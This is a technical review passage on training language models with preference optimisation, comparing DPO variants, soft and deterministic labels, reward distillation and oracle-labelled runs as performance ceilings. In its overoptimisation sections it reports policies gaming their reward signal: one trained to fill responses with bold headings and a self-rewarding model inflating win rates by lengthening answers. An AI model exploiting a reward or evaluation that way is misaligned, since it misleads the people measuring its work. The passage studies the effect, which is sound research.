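with a push of β(2q − 1) · σ(−(2q − 1) · u). An exact tie has 2q − 1 = 0 and no effect on training. For A against B the factor is 0.46, and the push starts at 0.23β, the same as for a soft label. This is true of every pair, because half of 2q − 1 is q − 0.5.

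The two methods diverge as training goes on. At u = 1 the soft label's push is zero, while geometric averaging still pushes with 0.18β. Geometric averaging has no finite optimum unless the pair is an exact tie. Beyond about u = 1.8 it pushes A over B harder than ordinary DPO does, because its smaller factor also makes the sigmoid flatten out later. Under geometric averaging, near-ties therefore contribute little early in training, but a long enough run would still increase their margins without limit.

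Furuta and colleagues trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, on labels from the larger PaLM 2-L. They asked the larger model which of two responses was better, took the probabilities it gave to the answers "(1)" and "(2)", and averaged over both orders. In the standard datasets most of these probabilities were above 0.95, so they built new pairs with more moderate probabilities. They also used Plasma Plan, a dataset of everyday plans such as how to see a film. The "skewed" version below leaves out pairs with q of 0.8 or more, and the "stairs" version contains more of the less confident pairs.

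The next table shows the share of test prompts on which PaLM 2-L preferred the trained model's response to one that PaLM 2-L wrote. The deterministic labels came from rounding the same probabilities. The paper's "conservative DPO" trains with a separate soft label for each pair and uses the same loss as Margin Matching.

| Data | Deterministic DPO | Soft-label DPO | Geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
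| Reddit TL;DR | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Plasma Plan | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Plasma Plan, skewed | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |
| Plasma Plan, stairs | 82.8% | 73.2% | 84.3% |

Geometric averaging scored 1.5 to 2.7 points higher than deterministic DPO on every dataset. The improvements over the baselines were statistically significant, and adding the same weighting to IPO also helped. Soft labels did worse than deterministic labels on five of the six datasets, by up to 16 points.

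The first two columns differ only in the label, so comparing them shows the label's effect. Geometric averaging keeps the hard winner and changes each pair's weight, so its advantage over DPO isn't evidence that the policy benefits from matching the probabilities.

### Fitting preferences and generating good text

Furuta and colleagues attribute the poor soft-label results to a mismatch of objectives, since a policy can predict preferences accurately without producing the best text. Their tests used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next word, so the output depended on the peak of the policy's distribution. A policy that reproduces the preference probabilities may still have its peak on a poor response.

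One illustration uses 100 possible actions whose reward rises along a line. The training data cluster around the 20th and 70th actions, and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. Soft-label training fits the preferences accurately, but the resulting policy peaks in the low-reward cluster. Deterministic DPO and geometric averaging move more probability to high-reward actions.

Results were similarly split on Plasma Plan, where the model trained with deterministic DPO produced plans that won more often, but soft-label DPO had the best average accuracy at predicting which of two plans the labeller preferred. The test pairs included plans from models absent from the training data. Deterministic DPO's accuracy fell from 94% on familiar pairs to 62% on pairs with GPT-4's plans and 66% on pairs with GPT-3.5's.

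The mismatch comes from the KL-regularised objective. Suppose the reference policy gives A a probability of 0.2 and B 0.8, A's reward is higher by 1, and β = 1. The regularised optimum gives A a probability of 0.40, so greedy decoding returns B. Training on soft labels correctly reaches this optimum. At β = 0.5, the optimum gives A 0.65, and greedy decoding returns A. A developer who plans to decode greedily and cares only about win rate should lower β or the label temperature before giving up on soft labels.

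With soft labels, the largest q in the data limits how large u should become. Soft labels did worst on the skewed Plasma Plan data, where q is always below 0.8 and so no pair has a target above u = 1.4. Deterministic DPO has no such limit, and win rates don't penalise it for moving far from the reference. PaLM 2-L also both labelled the pairs and judged the results. The limit on u could also explain why the same loss did well for Kim and colleagues and badly here, since they could raise γ until the targets suited their data, while the probabilities here came straight from PaLM 2-L.

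Furuta and colleagues also object that a soft label of 0.5 forces two equally good responses to become equally likely. In DPO, the label instead holds the policy margin at zero, which preserves the ratio of the probabilities that the reference policy gave the two responses. It has no effect at the start of training and acts only if training on other pairs changes that ratio. A tie therefore gives the policy some information, which geometric averaging discards.

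Discarding near-ties can still help if the probabilities are poor. In an online test on Plasma Plan, the policy labelled its own responses using its implied win probabilities. Rounding these to deterministic labels hurt performance, while geometric averaging gave the best results. A policy's probabilities for its own responses are unreliable when they are close to one half, and rounding treats them as certain.

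### Regression on the reward gap

A developer can also skip the sigmoid and fit the reward gap itself. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, use the loss

loss = (reward gap − u)²

Its push is 2β(reward gap − u). For A against B, this starts at 2β and reaches zero at u = 1, the same target as a soft label at T = 1. Fisch and colleagues prove that, if the pairs cover every prompt and possible response, the loss leads to the KL-regularised optimum for any finite reward, including one unrelated to the Bradley-Terry model.

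Regression puts more weight on wide gaps. At the start, A against C gets three times the push of A against B, compared with twice for soft labels. The difference is larger for a gap of 10. Once u reaches 5, regression's push is still 10β, but the soft label's is below 0.01β because the probabilities for gaps of 5 and 10 are almost the same (0.993 and 0.99995).

Their case for distillation begins with the infinite reward gaps that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues had identified. Suppose each response appears in only one pair and the policy can set the probability of each response freely. Then DPO reaches its minimum loss whenever every losing response has zero probability and every winner has some, however small, so the policy could put nearly all its probability on text that appears nowhere in the data.

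Fisch and colleagues also show how training could lead there, using a simple model that ignores word order. In this model, DPO raises the probability of words that the winner uses more often than the loser. If the main difference is one extra "please" in the winner, the text that gains most is "please" repeated, and the winner can become less likely than it was before training. The effect is stronger when the two responses are similar.

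Regression gives each margin a finite target. Like DPO and IPO, though, it can't prevent both responses in a pair from losing probability to text that isn't in the data.

The pessimistic variant addresses this, along with errors in the reward model. It uses a set of plausible reward models and looks for the policy with the highest worst-case value. That value is the policy's smallest improvement over the reference policy under any model in the set, minus the usual KL penalty. Each reward model in the set has its own optimal policy, and Fisch and colleagues prove that the solution is whichever of these is closest to the reference policy in KL(π_ref ‖ π).

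In practice, each training batch uses the reward model whose reward gaps the policy already matches best, and the loss includes a small multiple of the KL divergence between the reference policy and the trained policy. This divergence is averaged over the reference policy's responses, so it grows when the trained policy assigns less probability to text that the reference would produce.

### Distillation from biased and unbiased data

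To test robustness, Fisch and colleagues trained an oracle reward model on human comparisons of Reddit summaries and relabelled the pairs with it. They selected training sets of 30,000 of these pairs, in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. They then trained a new reward model on each set and distilled it into a PaLM 2-XS policy. They scored the resulting policies with the oracle and tried β values from 0.01 to 100 for each DPO variant.

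When the longer summary won in half the pairs or fewer, every distillation method beat both DPO and IPO. The best was usually a pessimistic ensemble of five reward models, each trained on a subset with a different length bias. The policy often ended up matching an ensemble member whose bias was opposite to that of the policy's training data. When the longer summary won in more than 60% of pairs, distilling a single reward model worked best.

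On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with no added bias and Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, the differences were small. Plain distillation beat the starting model on 65.6% of prompts, and DPO beat it on 64.2%. Compared directly, distillation and DPO each won 48.2% of the time. The ensemble beat DPO by 49.7% to 46.9%.

These experiments change more than the label. Distillation also replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, and its reward model combines evidence from many pairs before the policy is trained. Training DPO on soft labels from the same reward model would have separated these effects. Adding the KL term to DPO with hard labels did not help relative to distillation, so regularisation alone probably doesn't account for the gains.

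*Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, by Nath, Jung and colleagues, combines regression with a hard label. Their method, DRDO, gives the policy an extra output layer that predicts rewards, and uses the loss

loss = (reward gap − predicted gap)² − α · (1 − p)^γ · log[π(winner) / (1 − π(loser))]

Here p = σ(log π(winner) − log π(loser)), and α and γ are settings. This γ is unrelated to the label temperature. DRDO uses no reference policy.

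For A against B, the regression raises the predicted gap towards 1 with a gradient of size 2(1 − predicted gap). This gradient acts on the reward layer and affects text generation only through the weights that the reward and text outputs share. The last term trains text generation on the hard label. At γ = 2, its weight (1 − p)^γ is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.07 when p is 0.73, regardless of the reward gap. DRDO therefore keeps training on near-ties until the policy clearly favours the recorded winner, while geometric averaging gives near-ties little weight.

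Nath and colleagues trained Phi-3-Mini on Reddit summaries and tested it on news articles, with GPT-4o as the judge. DRDO beat DPO and Fisch and colleagues' ensemble on 78% to 81% of about 1,000 articles. Its advantage over DPO was smaller when each was compared with human-written summaries, which won 52.8% of comparisons with DRDO and 58.5% with DPO. A small but consistent advantage in style, such as leaving out stray remarks after the summary, could produce both results.

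DRDO's lead was also about the same whether annotators had been confident or unsure about the training pairs, although the method was meant to help most with the unsure ones. On the AlpacaEval instructions, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, DRDO won about 62% of comparisons with each rival.

In an ablation on 40 articles, the full DRDO method beat the version without reward regression on 85% of them and the version with only regression on 90%. The first result suggests that predicting reward gaps helps the policy, but the sample is small. The second is unsurprising, since regression alone trains the text only indirectly. Because DRDO drops the reference policy and changes the loss, none of its comparisons with DPO isolates the effect of the label.

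### A hard label with an offset

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, always label the higher-scoring response as the winner but ask for a larger margin when the gap is larger:

loss = −log σ(u − Δ)

The offset Δ grows with the reward gap, and the push is β · σ(Δ − u). If Δ equals the gap, the push for A against B starts at 0.73β and falls to 0.50β when u reaches Δ. The loss keeps falling as u grows past Δ, so the offset acts as a minimum margin rather than a target, and the optimal margin is still infinite.

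In most of their experiments, Amini and colleagues set the offset Δ to the logarithm of the gap g, which makes the starting push β · g / (1 + g). A gap of 1 gives an offset of zero, which is ordinary DPO. Smaller gaps give negative offsets and weaker pushes, so this version also reduces the effect of near-ties.

The first experiment trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the reward. Negative reviews scored at most 0.5 and positive ones at least 1.5, so two reviews with the same sentiment differed by at most 0.5. These pairs started with a weight of no more than a third of β, while pairs with opposite sentiments started with between a half and two thirds of β. Much of the method's benefit here may have come from giving less weight to pairs whose order hardly mattered.

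They trained each method with a range of β values, sampled reviews from each trained model twice, and looked for results that no other result beat on both reward and KL. With 5,000 and 10,000 pairs, all of these came from models trained with an offset, and with 7,500 pairs 66% did. They also trained GPT-Neo 2.7B to avoid toxic text. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, the offset cut toxicity almost in half, while DPO barely changed it. With 10,000 pairs the methods were closer, and 57% of the best results came from models trained with an offset.

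This comparison includes how far each policy moved from the reference, which a win rate leaves out. Runs whose offset grew with the logarithm of the gap reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL of 0.4, while runs that used the raw gap needed a KL of about 1 to reach the same reward.

The evidence on summaries is weaker. Amini and colleagues trained GPT-J 6B on Reddit summaries, took the gaps from human quality scores, and had GPT-4 compare the offset model's summaries with DPO's on 100 prompts. At five sampling temperatures, the offset model won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the comparisons. The standard error for 100 prompts is about 5 points, so only the 62% clearly differs from an even split.

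### The methods on one pair

The table gives each method's push in units of β. DRDO is missing because its reward gap doesn't act directly on the policy margin.

| Method | Start, gap 0.2 | Start, gap 1 | At u = 1, gap 1 | Target, gap 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, deterministic label | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.27 | none |
| Conservative DPO, ε = 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.17 | u = 2.2 |
| Soft label, T = 1 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0 | u = 1 |
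| Geometric averaging | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.18 | none |
| Regression on the gap | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0 | u = 1 |
| Offset equal to the gap | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.50 | none |
| Offset equal to the log of the gap | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.27 | none |

Soft labels and regression use the reward gap to set how far the policy should move. Geometric averaging and the offsets use it to set how much each pair counts, and they still rely on early stopping to keep the margins finite. A developer who wants β to control the distance from the reference policy needs a method whose target depends on the gap. A developer who wants the highest win rate from a short run may do better with weighting.

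### Errors in the scale of the scores

Multiplying every score by 3 changes a soft label but not a deterministic one. If a reward model's score gaps are three times too wide, a soft label that should be 0.73 becomes 0.95, and DPO trains the policy toward three times the right margin. Soft labels thus pass the reward model's errors of scale on to the policy, and so do sampled labels, because the code draws them from the same probabilities.

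Deterministic labels have this problem too. Soft labels approach them as the scores grow without bound, so deterministic labels overstate the preference more than any overconfident reward model could. In this example, the soft label of 0.95 is closer to 0.73 than the deterministic label of 1 is.

The objection is stronger when the reward model's gaps are too narrow. If every gap is a tenth of its true size, the soft label for A against C is 0.57 when it should be 0.95, and the deterministic label of 1 is much closer. For this pair, the soft label is closer to the truth only if the reward model's gap is more than three quarters of the true one. For A against B, the soft label is closer at any scale, since even 0.5 is nearer to the true value of 0.73 than 1 is.

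If all the reward gaps are wrong by the same factor, the developer can correct them by adjusting the label temperature, as the Ministral developers did to calibrate theirs. But no single temperature can correct a reward model that is overconfident about code and underconfident about conversation. Kim and colleagues chose γ by validation accuracy, which depends only on how the trained model orders responses, so their probabilities may not be calibrated. Whether a reward model's probabilities match people's choices has to be tested empirically.

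The methods also differ in how much such errors harm training. With geometric averaging, a wrong scale changes the weight of each pair but doesn't set a wrong target. With a logarithmic offset, tripling every gap adds log 3 to every offset. Regression is the most sensitive because it squares the error, so a pair with a spurious gap of 20 starts with 400 times the loss of a pair with a gap of 1.

*DPO-PRO* (2025) treats the preference probability itself as uncertain and trains the policy against unfavourable errors in it. This is equivalent to DPO with a penalty on confident predictions where the preference is weak. In a simplified version, where q could be wrong by up to δ in either direction, the worst-case loss is the soft-label loss plus δ times the absolute value of u. With δ = 0.1, the target for A against B falls from 0.73 to 0.63. For a pair with q = 0.55, the target margin becomes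 zero, so the policy keeps the reference policy's ratio. In tests on standard benchmarks and a public health task, *DPO-PRO* was more robust to noisy preferences than existing DPO variants.

Cao and colleagues use an expectation-maximisation algorithm to infer the probability that a recorded label is correct. This probability doesn't measure how much better the winner is. A reward model can rank A above B with certainty even when the gap between their scores is only 0.2, and a soft label reflects the size of that gap.

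## What an oracle-labelled run can bound

An oracle-labelled run and an ordinary run must differ only in label accuracy for the first run's score to be an upper bound on the second's, and for the gap between them to show how much the ordinary labels lowered the score. Researchers often interpret the scores this way, but published runs often differ in other ways too, and some ordinary runs have scored higher than the oracle-labelled run.

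### Oracles in games, robotics and text

Oracle labelling is older than DPO. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players on comparisons between short clips of behaviour. These tasks have a built-in reward, such as the game score, so a program could replace the human labeller and always prefer the clip with the higher reward. The resulting labels were deterministic, except for ties.

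Oracle labels didn't always lead to higher reward than human labels. On a task in which a four-legged robot learns to walk, human labels did clearly better, measured by the oracle's own reward. Christiano and colleagues thought this was because they had asked people to prefer clips where the robot stood upright. A robot that can stand is closer to walking, so it learned the task faster from these labels even though they reflected the reward less accurately.

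Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built *B-Pref*, a benchmark for the same kind of training, around a family of scripted teachers. The basic teacher draws its preference from the Bradley-Terry model with an adjustable "rationality constant", the inverse of the label temperature. An infinite constant gives the perfectly consistent oracle. Other teachers flip some labels at random, skip pairs in which neither clip is good, or label close pairs as ties. Lee and colleagues reported each result as a share of the reward earned by an agent trained directly on the true reward. This ceiling used no preference labels, so it didn't depend on how many comparisons the teacher answered.

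Most language tasks have no built-in reward, so a reward model has to supply one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human labellers with a fixed gold reward model because human comparisons cost too much to collect at the scale they needed. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B on prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data, with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model as the labeller. They used the reward model only to compare two responses, as a human annotator would. They write that it labels under the Bradley-Terry assumption, which suggests sampled labels. But other researchers have used similar wording for a rule that always picks the higher-scoring response, so we can't tell from the phrase alone which rule the code applied.

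### Two externally labelled runs that lost

A self-rewarding model writes several responses to each prompt, ranks them itself, trains on these preference labels with DPO, and repeats the process. If it stops improving, its labels are an obvious possible cause.

*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) includes an externally labelled run to show the upper bound of self-rewarding training. Versions of Llama-3 and Llama-2 with about 7 billion parameters wrote five responses to each prompt. In the self-rewarding run, a response's score was how far training had already raised its log-probability above the reference policy's. In the externally labelled run, which they call "Oracle", the scores came from InternLM2, a separately trained reward model, and Wang and colleagues improved them using the known answers to benchmark questions. Both runs paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring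 one and labelled the pair deterministically.

CREAM, a third method, also uses the model's own scores, but it softens every label in a round by the same amount. It softens them more when the current model's rankings agree less with the previous model's. In effect, it is conservative DPO with a smoothing rate estimated from the data. The table shows average accuracy on five tests of reasoning, knowledge and school maths.

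| Run | Llama-3, round 1 | Llama-3, round 2 | Llama-2, round 1 | Llama-2, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 80.99 | 80.71 | 48.00 | 40.08 |
| CREAM | 81.72 | 83.37 | 48.83 | 50.51 |
| Oracle | 83.09 | 82.12 | 58.86 | 59.35 |

After supervised fine-tuning, the two models scored 80.24 and 49.35. CREAM finished almost 9 points below the Oracle ceiling on Llama-2 but 1.25 points above it on Llama-3. Nearly all of that lead comes from GSM8K, a test of maths problems, where the Oracle run fell from 80.8% to 76.0% in its second round and CREAM rose to 81.7%. If each method were scored on its better round, the lead would shrink to 0.3 points.

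Wang and colleagues plausibly credit the result to CREAM's regularisation, but the Oracle run trained on hard labels and CREAM on softened ones, so the runs differ in both loss and labeller. A fair test of the ceiling would combine oracle labels with CREAM's softening.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, report a method that beat an oracle-labelled run by a larger margin. They trained Mistral-7B for three rounds and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Plain self-rewarding ended at 10.7%, a run with labels from a Skywork reward model at 15.9%, and their own method at 24.9%.

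Their method changes much more than the labels. At every training step the model judges each pair in two ways, by answering a prompt that asks which response is better and by its implied DPO rewards. Training keeps only the pairs on which the two judgments agree, and an extra loss term trains the two to agree more often. The method also corrects for length and adjusts the reference policy. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the last round, removing one component each time, the win rate never fell below 22.4%, so no single component explains the 9-point lead. They suggest that the Skywork model did worse because its training data didn't resemble these responses. That may be true, but this comparison can't separate that effect from the other differences.

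### Splitting the shortfall

Suppose that all scores come from the oracle, for example its average reward minus the KL penalty. The shortfall of an ordinary run then splits into two parts:

best reachable score − ordinary run = (oracle-labelled run − ordinary run) + (best reachable score − oracle-labelled run)

The first bracket is the shortfall caused by label error. The second is the shortfall caused by everything that better labels don't change, such as the choice of pairs, the training algorithm, and the limited number of labels and steps. The equation omits a further shortfall, because the policy with the highest oracle score may not be the one people want. A run that uses the oracle for both labels and scores can't measure this shortfall.

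In CREAM, accuracy is a reasonable stand-in for the oracle's score because the known answers helped to produce the labels. After the first round, self-rewarding was less accurate than the oracle-labelled run by 2.1 points on Llama-3 and 10.9 on Llama-2. These gaps reflect more than label error, because the labeller also chose which two of the five responses to pair, so changing the labeller changed the pairs too. The second-round gaps, 1.4 and 19.3 points, are harder to interpret because by then the two runs were training on responses from different models.

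The second bracket is harder to measure because the best reachable score is usually unknown. For the KL-regularised objective there is a formula. If the optimal policy is substituted into the objective, the reward cancels for every response and leaves β · log Z(x), so

best objective = β · log(average of exp(r(x, y) / β) over the reference policy's responses)

In the toy case with β = 1 this gives log 9.49, or 2.25, the same as the optimum calculated earlier. For a language model, the average can depend heavily on rare responses with very high scores. A sample will usually miss them, so the estimate will be too low. Researchers can still put a lower limit on the second bracket by subtracting the oracle-labelled run's score from the best score any run has achieved with the same oracle.

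### Conditions for an upper bound

An oracle-labelled run bounds what better labels could achieve if it has the same prompts, pairs, algorithm, tuning effort and budget as the runs it is meant to bound, and if its score measures what the labels are meant to improve. The bound is strict for the KL-regularised objective if the run also uses sampled or soft oracle labels at T = 1, data are unlimited, the pairs cover the responses, and the policy can represent the optimum. Under these conditions, the target of DPO training is the policy that maximises that objective.

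The bound is weaker when data is limited. Another run can beat the oracle-labelled run by chance, so a single training seed isn't enough. The walking robot example also shows that training can sometimes progress faster with less accurate labels. A run on sampled oracle labels doesn't bound the results possible with the oracle's scores, because soft labels from the same scores carry no sampling noise.

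Wang and colleagues used β = 0.1 and the same learning rate in every preference round, which is fair in one sense. But if one labeller's data move the policy much further than another's, a single β can't be best for both. Giving each labeller the same number of trial runs and reporting its best one is harder to arrange, but would be a better basis for a ceiling.

Deterministic oracle labels favour raw reward, so they don't give an upper bound on the KL-regularised objective. In the toy case they lead to an objective of 1.90, while labels sampled at T = 2 lead to 2.16, even though 28% of the sampled labels contradict the oracle's ranking. Using the deterministic run as the bound would then give a negative estimate of the harm from label error. If average reward is the only score, sampled oracle labels may not give an upper bound either, because deterministic labels from a less accurate model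 could beat them as long as that model ranked most pairs correctly.

### Better pairs under the same labeller

Feng and colleagues kept the labeller fixed and changed which responses it compared. In ordinary sampling, both responses come from the current policy. PILAF does this half the time. Otherwise it takes one response from a version of the policy that exaggerates its differences from the reference policy, and the other from a version that reduces them. If h stands for the logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next token, the two versions use

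(1 + β) · h_policy − β · h_reference

(1 − β) · h_policy + β · h_reference

The argument for this choice starts from a mismatch between two gradients. DPO's average gradient on a pair depends on a difference in win probabilities, σ(true gap) − σ(implied gap), while the gradient of the KL-regularised objective depends on the difference between the gaps themselves. A slightly idealised version of PILAF samples pairs at rates that roughly cancel the sigmoid's nonlinearity. Feng and colleagues prove that the DPO gradient then points in the direction that raises the objective fastest, apart from a second-order error. The proof assumes Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it doesn't cover deterministic labels.

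The next table shows their results after the second round of iterative DPO at β = 0.1. All the runs started from the same policy.

| Responses compared | Reward | KL | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two from the current policy | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 |
| Best and worst of 8, by the policy's implied reward | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 |
| One from the policy, one from the reference | −10.51 | 22.86 | −12.80 |
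| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 |

The Skywork model labelled the pairs in every row. Using the first row alone as the upper bound would understate the bound by at least 1.4 points, about three quarters of which comes from PILAF's smaller KL. The third row also uses a modified loss, so its gain may not come from the pairs alone. PILAF needs no more labels than ordinary sampling, but generating each pair takes about one and a half times as much computation.

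Even correct labels give DPO no direct signal about responses missing from the pairs. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend generating new pairs from the improved policy and training again.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much this can matter in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on user prompts, and a reward model, Athene-RM-8B, chose the best and worst responses to each. In offline DPO, the starting model wrote all the responses. Other runs updated the model that wrote the responses, either every few steps or every step. In separate runs on maths problems, a program labelled each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the known solution.

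| Training | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 as judge | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o as judge | Math500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 27.3% | 21.3% | 47.4% |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% | 38.3% | 53.7% |
| Updated every 10 steps | 81.6% | 59.4% | 57.2% |
| Updated every step | 83.1% | 60.1% | 58.7% |

The labeller and the labelling rule are the same within each kind of task, and neither GPT judge supplied any labels. Fresh responses added 30 points with one judge and 22 with the other. Updating every 10 steps did nearly as well as updating constantly. But online training keeps sending new responses to the labeller, so the comparison doesn't hold the labelling budget fixed.

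The maths labeller is about as close to a true oracle as language-model training gets, and offline DPO with its labels still finished 5 points below online DPO. Label error can explain very little of that gap. A label temperature of 1 also isn't always a neutral choice. The labeller scores a right answer 1 and a wrong one 0, so a Bradley-Terry draw at T = 1 would pick the wrong answer as the winner 27% of the time. Deterministic labels are the sensible choice here because the scores measure correctness and aren't on a Bradley-Terry scale.

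### A protein model with a known answer

In *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget*, Kalisz, Simons and colleagues (2026) held the number of oracle calls fixed. They tried to improve the calmodulin predictions of Boltz-2, a model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Calmodulin's structure is known from crystallography, and their oracle was the TM-score, which compares a predicted structure with the measured one. The score has a maximum of 1, and a value above 0.5 means the two structures share the same overall fold. Each DPO pair combined a structure that scored above the median with one that scored below it, so the labels were always right by TM-score.

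Offline DPO generated and scored all its structures before training. Its predictions averaged 0.55 to 0.57 whether the oracle had scored 100 structures or 1,000. Generating structures and keeping the top tenth gave about 0.60 without training, although that method uses the oracle to choose its final answers. Online DPO, which spread its oracle calls over several rounds of sampling and training, averaged 0.71 with 1,000 calls. Searching over the model's random inputs without changing its weights levelled off at about 0.81 with fewer than 1,000 calls.

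For offline DPO, the harm from label error is therefore zero and the second bracket is at least 0.24. Neither more labels nor more computing time reduced it, even though each offline run at the largest budget took about 22 hours, compared with an hour and a half for an online run. Kalisz and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to sampling from the updated model. Their online runs also reset the reference policy in every round, which loosens the KL penalty, so the fresh samples may not account for all the gains.

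These runs used the TM-score for both labelling and evaluation. That matters less than it would with a reward model, because the TM-score is computed against a measured structure. But some proteins have several functionally relevant shapes, and a score based on one of them can't reward the others.

### Crude labels that cost nothing

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) labelled preference pairs by model size, a much cruder method than using an oracle. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had already completed supervised fine-tuning, on pairs of responses from Qwen 2.5 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B to the same prompts. The 3B model's response was always the winner. Lambert describes the same rule for Olmo 3, but here the chosen response came from a model no stronger overall than the one being trained.

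DPO on these pairs raised the average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. DPO on the original Tülu 3 preference data raised it to 63.0. Those data contain responses from much larger models, and GPT-4o scored the responses for about $10,000.

Geng and colleagues then had GPT-4o relabel the Qwen pairs. It agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of them, and training on its labels gave an average of 62.9. They describe the two sets of labels as comparable on everything except AlpacaEval 2. This comparison isolates label error better than any other in this section, because only the labels changed. If GPT-4o counts as the oracle, the size rule has a disagreement rate of 19.5%, and removing the disagreement lowered the average by half a point. In the earlier experiments, randomly flipping 20% of the labels lowered the win rate by 5 to 8.5 points.

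The contrast is smaller than it looks. Most of the 11 benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, which GPT-4o's ratings measure only indirectly, so the condition about the score is not met. GPT-4o's ratings are also sometimes wrong, and Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that its predecessor, GPT-4, agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time. When the smaller model does write the better response, the difference may be small, and then the wrong label does less harm than a random flip.

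They also prove that such labels can work in a simpler setting. A student model, a logistic regression, trains to prefer the answers of one teacher over those of a weaker one. Let α₀, α_c and α_r be the cosine similarities between the true parameters and those of the student, the stronger teacher and the weaker teacher. The useful part of the training signal is then

(α_c − α_r) · (1 − α₀²)

This is positive whenever the stronger teacher is better on average, even if both teachers are worse than the student and many individual labels are wrong. The teachers' errors can cancel the signal if they align with the student's errors, but this rarely happens with many parameters. Training has to stop in time, though, because longer training also teaches the student the teachers' mistakes.

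A better chosen response doesn't guarantee a better trained model. Geng and colleagues trained the same model on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Gains grew with the difference in average response quality, which GPT-4o rated on a five-point scale, until that difference reached about 0.55 points, and then levelled off. Two pairings made the model worse than before training. Both used chosen responses from the 72-billion-parameter model and rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. Geng and colleagues attribute this to DPO lowering the probability of both responses, which were much better than the trained model's own. More accurate labels wouldn't obviously have fixed that, so an oracle-labelled run on those pairs might have set a "ceiling" below the starting model's performance.

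### Overoptimisation with correct labels

In the 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold reward model labelled the data for a second, "proxy" reward model. Optimising a policy against the proxy raised the gold score at first and eventually lowered it. The labels were right by definition, but the proxy had learned from a limited number of them and was wrong elsewhere. With d for the square root of the KL from the starting policy, they fitted the gold score with the curves

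best-of-n sampling: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The coefficients a and b differ between best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and they change smoothly with the size of the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = a / (2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning.

DPO has no separate proxy, but the policy's implicit rewards can fail in the same way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports consistent overoptimisation at different KL budgets for DPO, IPO and SLiC. The models had 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and limited compute ruled out larger ones.

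Results from 2025 suggest that the problem persists. Feng and colleagues started some online runs from a policy that had overfitted an older dataset. With ordinary sampling, the policy's KL climbed quickly while its gains in oracle reward shrank, even though the oracle labelled every new pair. The run with PILAF was unsteady at first but ended with higher reward and a much lower KL. In the Skywork-labelled run of Zhou and colleagues, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose in all three rounds, while the MT-bench score peaked at 5.93 after the first round and ended at 5.80, a drop small enough to be noise.

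The final policy of an oracle-labelled run can be worse than an earlier one, as it was for CREAM's Oracle run on Llama-3. Lanchantin and colleagues guarded against this by keeping the checkpoint with the highest length-normalised reward on held-out prompts.

Training can also raise an oracle's score when the score is a poor goal. Geng and colleagues give an extreme example, measuring quality by the number of bold section headings in a response. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on pairs where the winner had three headings and the loser two. The average rose from 5.9 headings per response to 81.1, with almost every word a heading. All the labels were correct, but deterministic labels show only that more headings are better, not how many would be enough. When both responses in a pair had three headings, the average barely moved, to 6.1.

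This model would have scored very well on an evaluation that counted headings. An independent judge would detect such a failure only if it didn't share the labeller's weakness. When Mistral-7B-Instruct labelled its own responses in the study by Zhou and colleagues, its win rate with a GPT-4 judge rose from 16.1% to 28.4% over three rounds, but its responses also grew 85% longer. Corrected for length, the win rate was 23.5% before training, 26.7% after the first round and 24.0% after the third.

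### Reporting an oracle-labelled run

A report of an oracle-labelled run should first state the labelling rule. If the labels are sampled or soft, it should also give the temperature and the typical size of the reward gaps. If the oracle chose the pairs, the report should include a second run in which the oracle relabels the ordinary run's pairs, as GPT-4o did for the Qwen responses.

Two disagreement rates are useful. The first is the share of the oracle's labels that contradict its own ranking, which is zero under the deterministic rule. The second is the share of pairs on which the ordinary labeller disagrees with the oracle's ranking, which shows how much label error the oracle run removed. If the second rate is only a few per cent, the ordinary and oracle runs should score about the same, and the ceiling gives little information about what a better labeller could do on harder pairs.

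The report should also include scores from a judge that supplied no labels, because a different judge may rank the methods differently. The oracle's own score is still worth reporting, since it is needed to separate label error from other limits.

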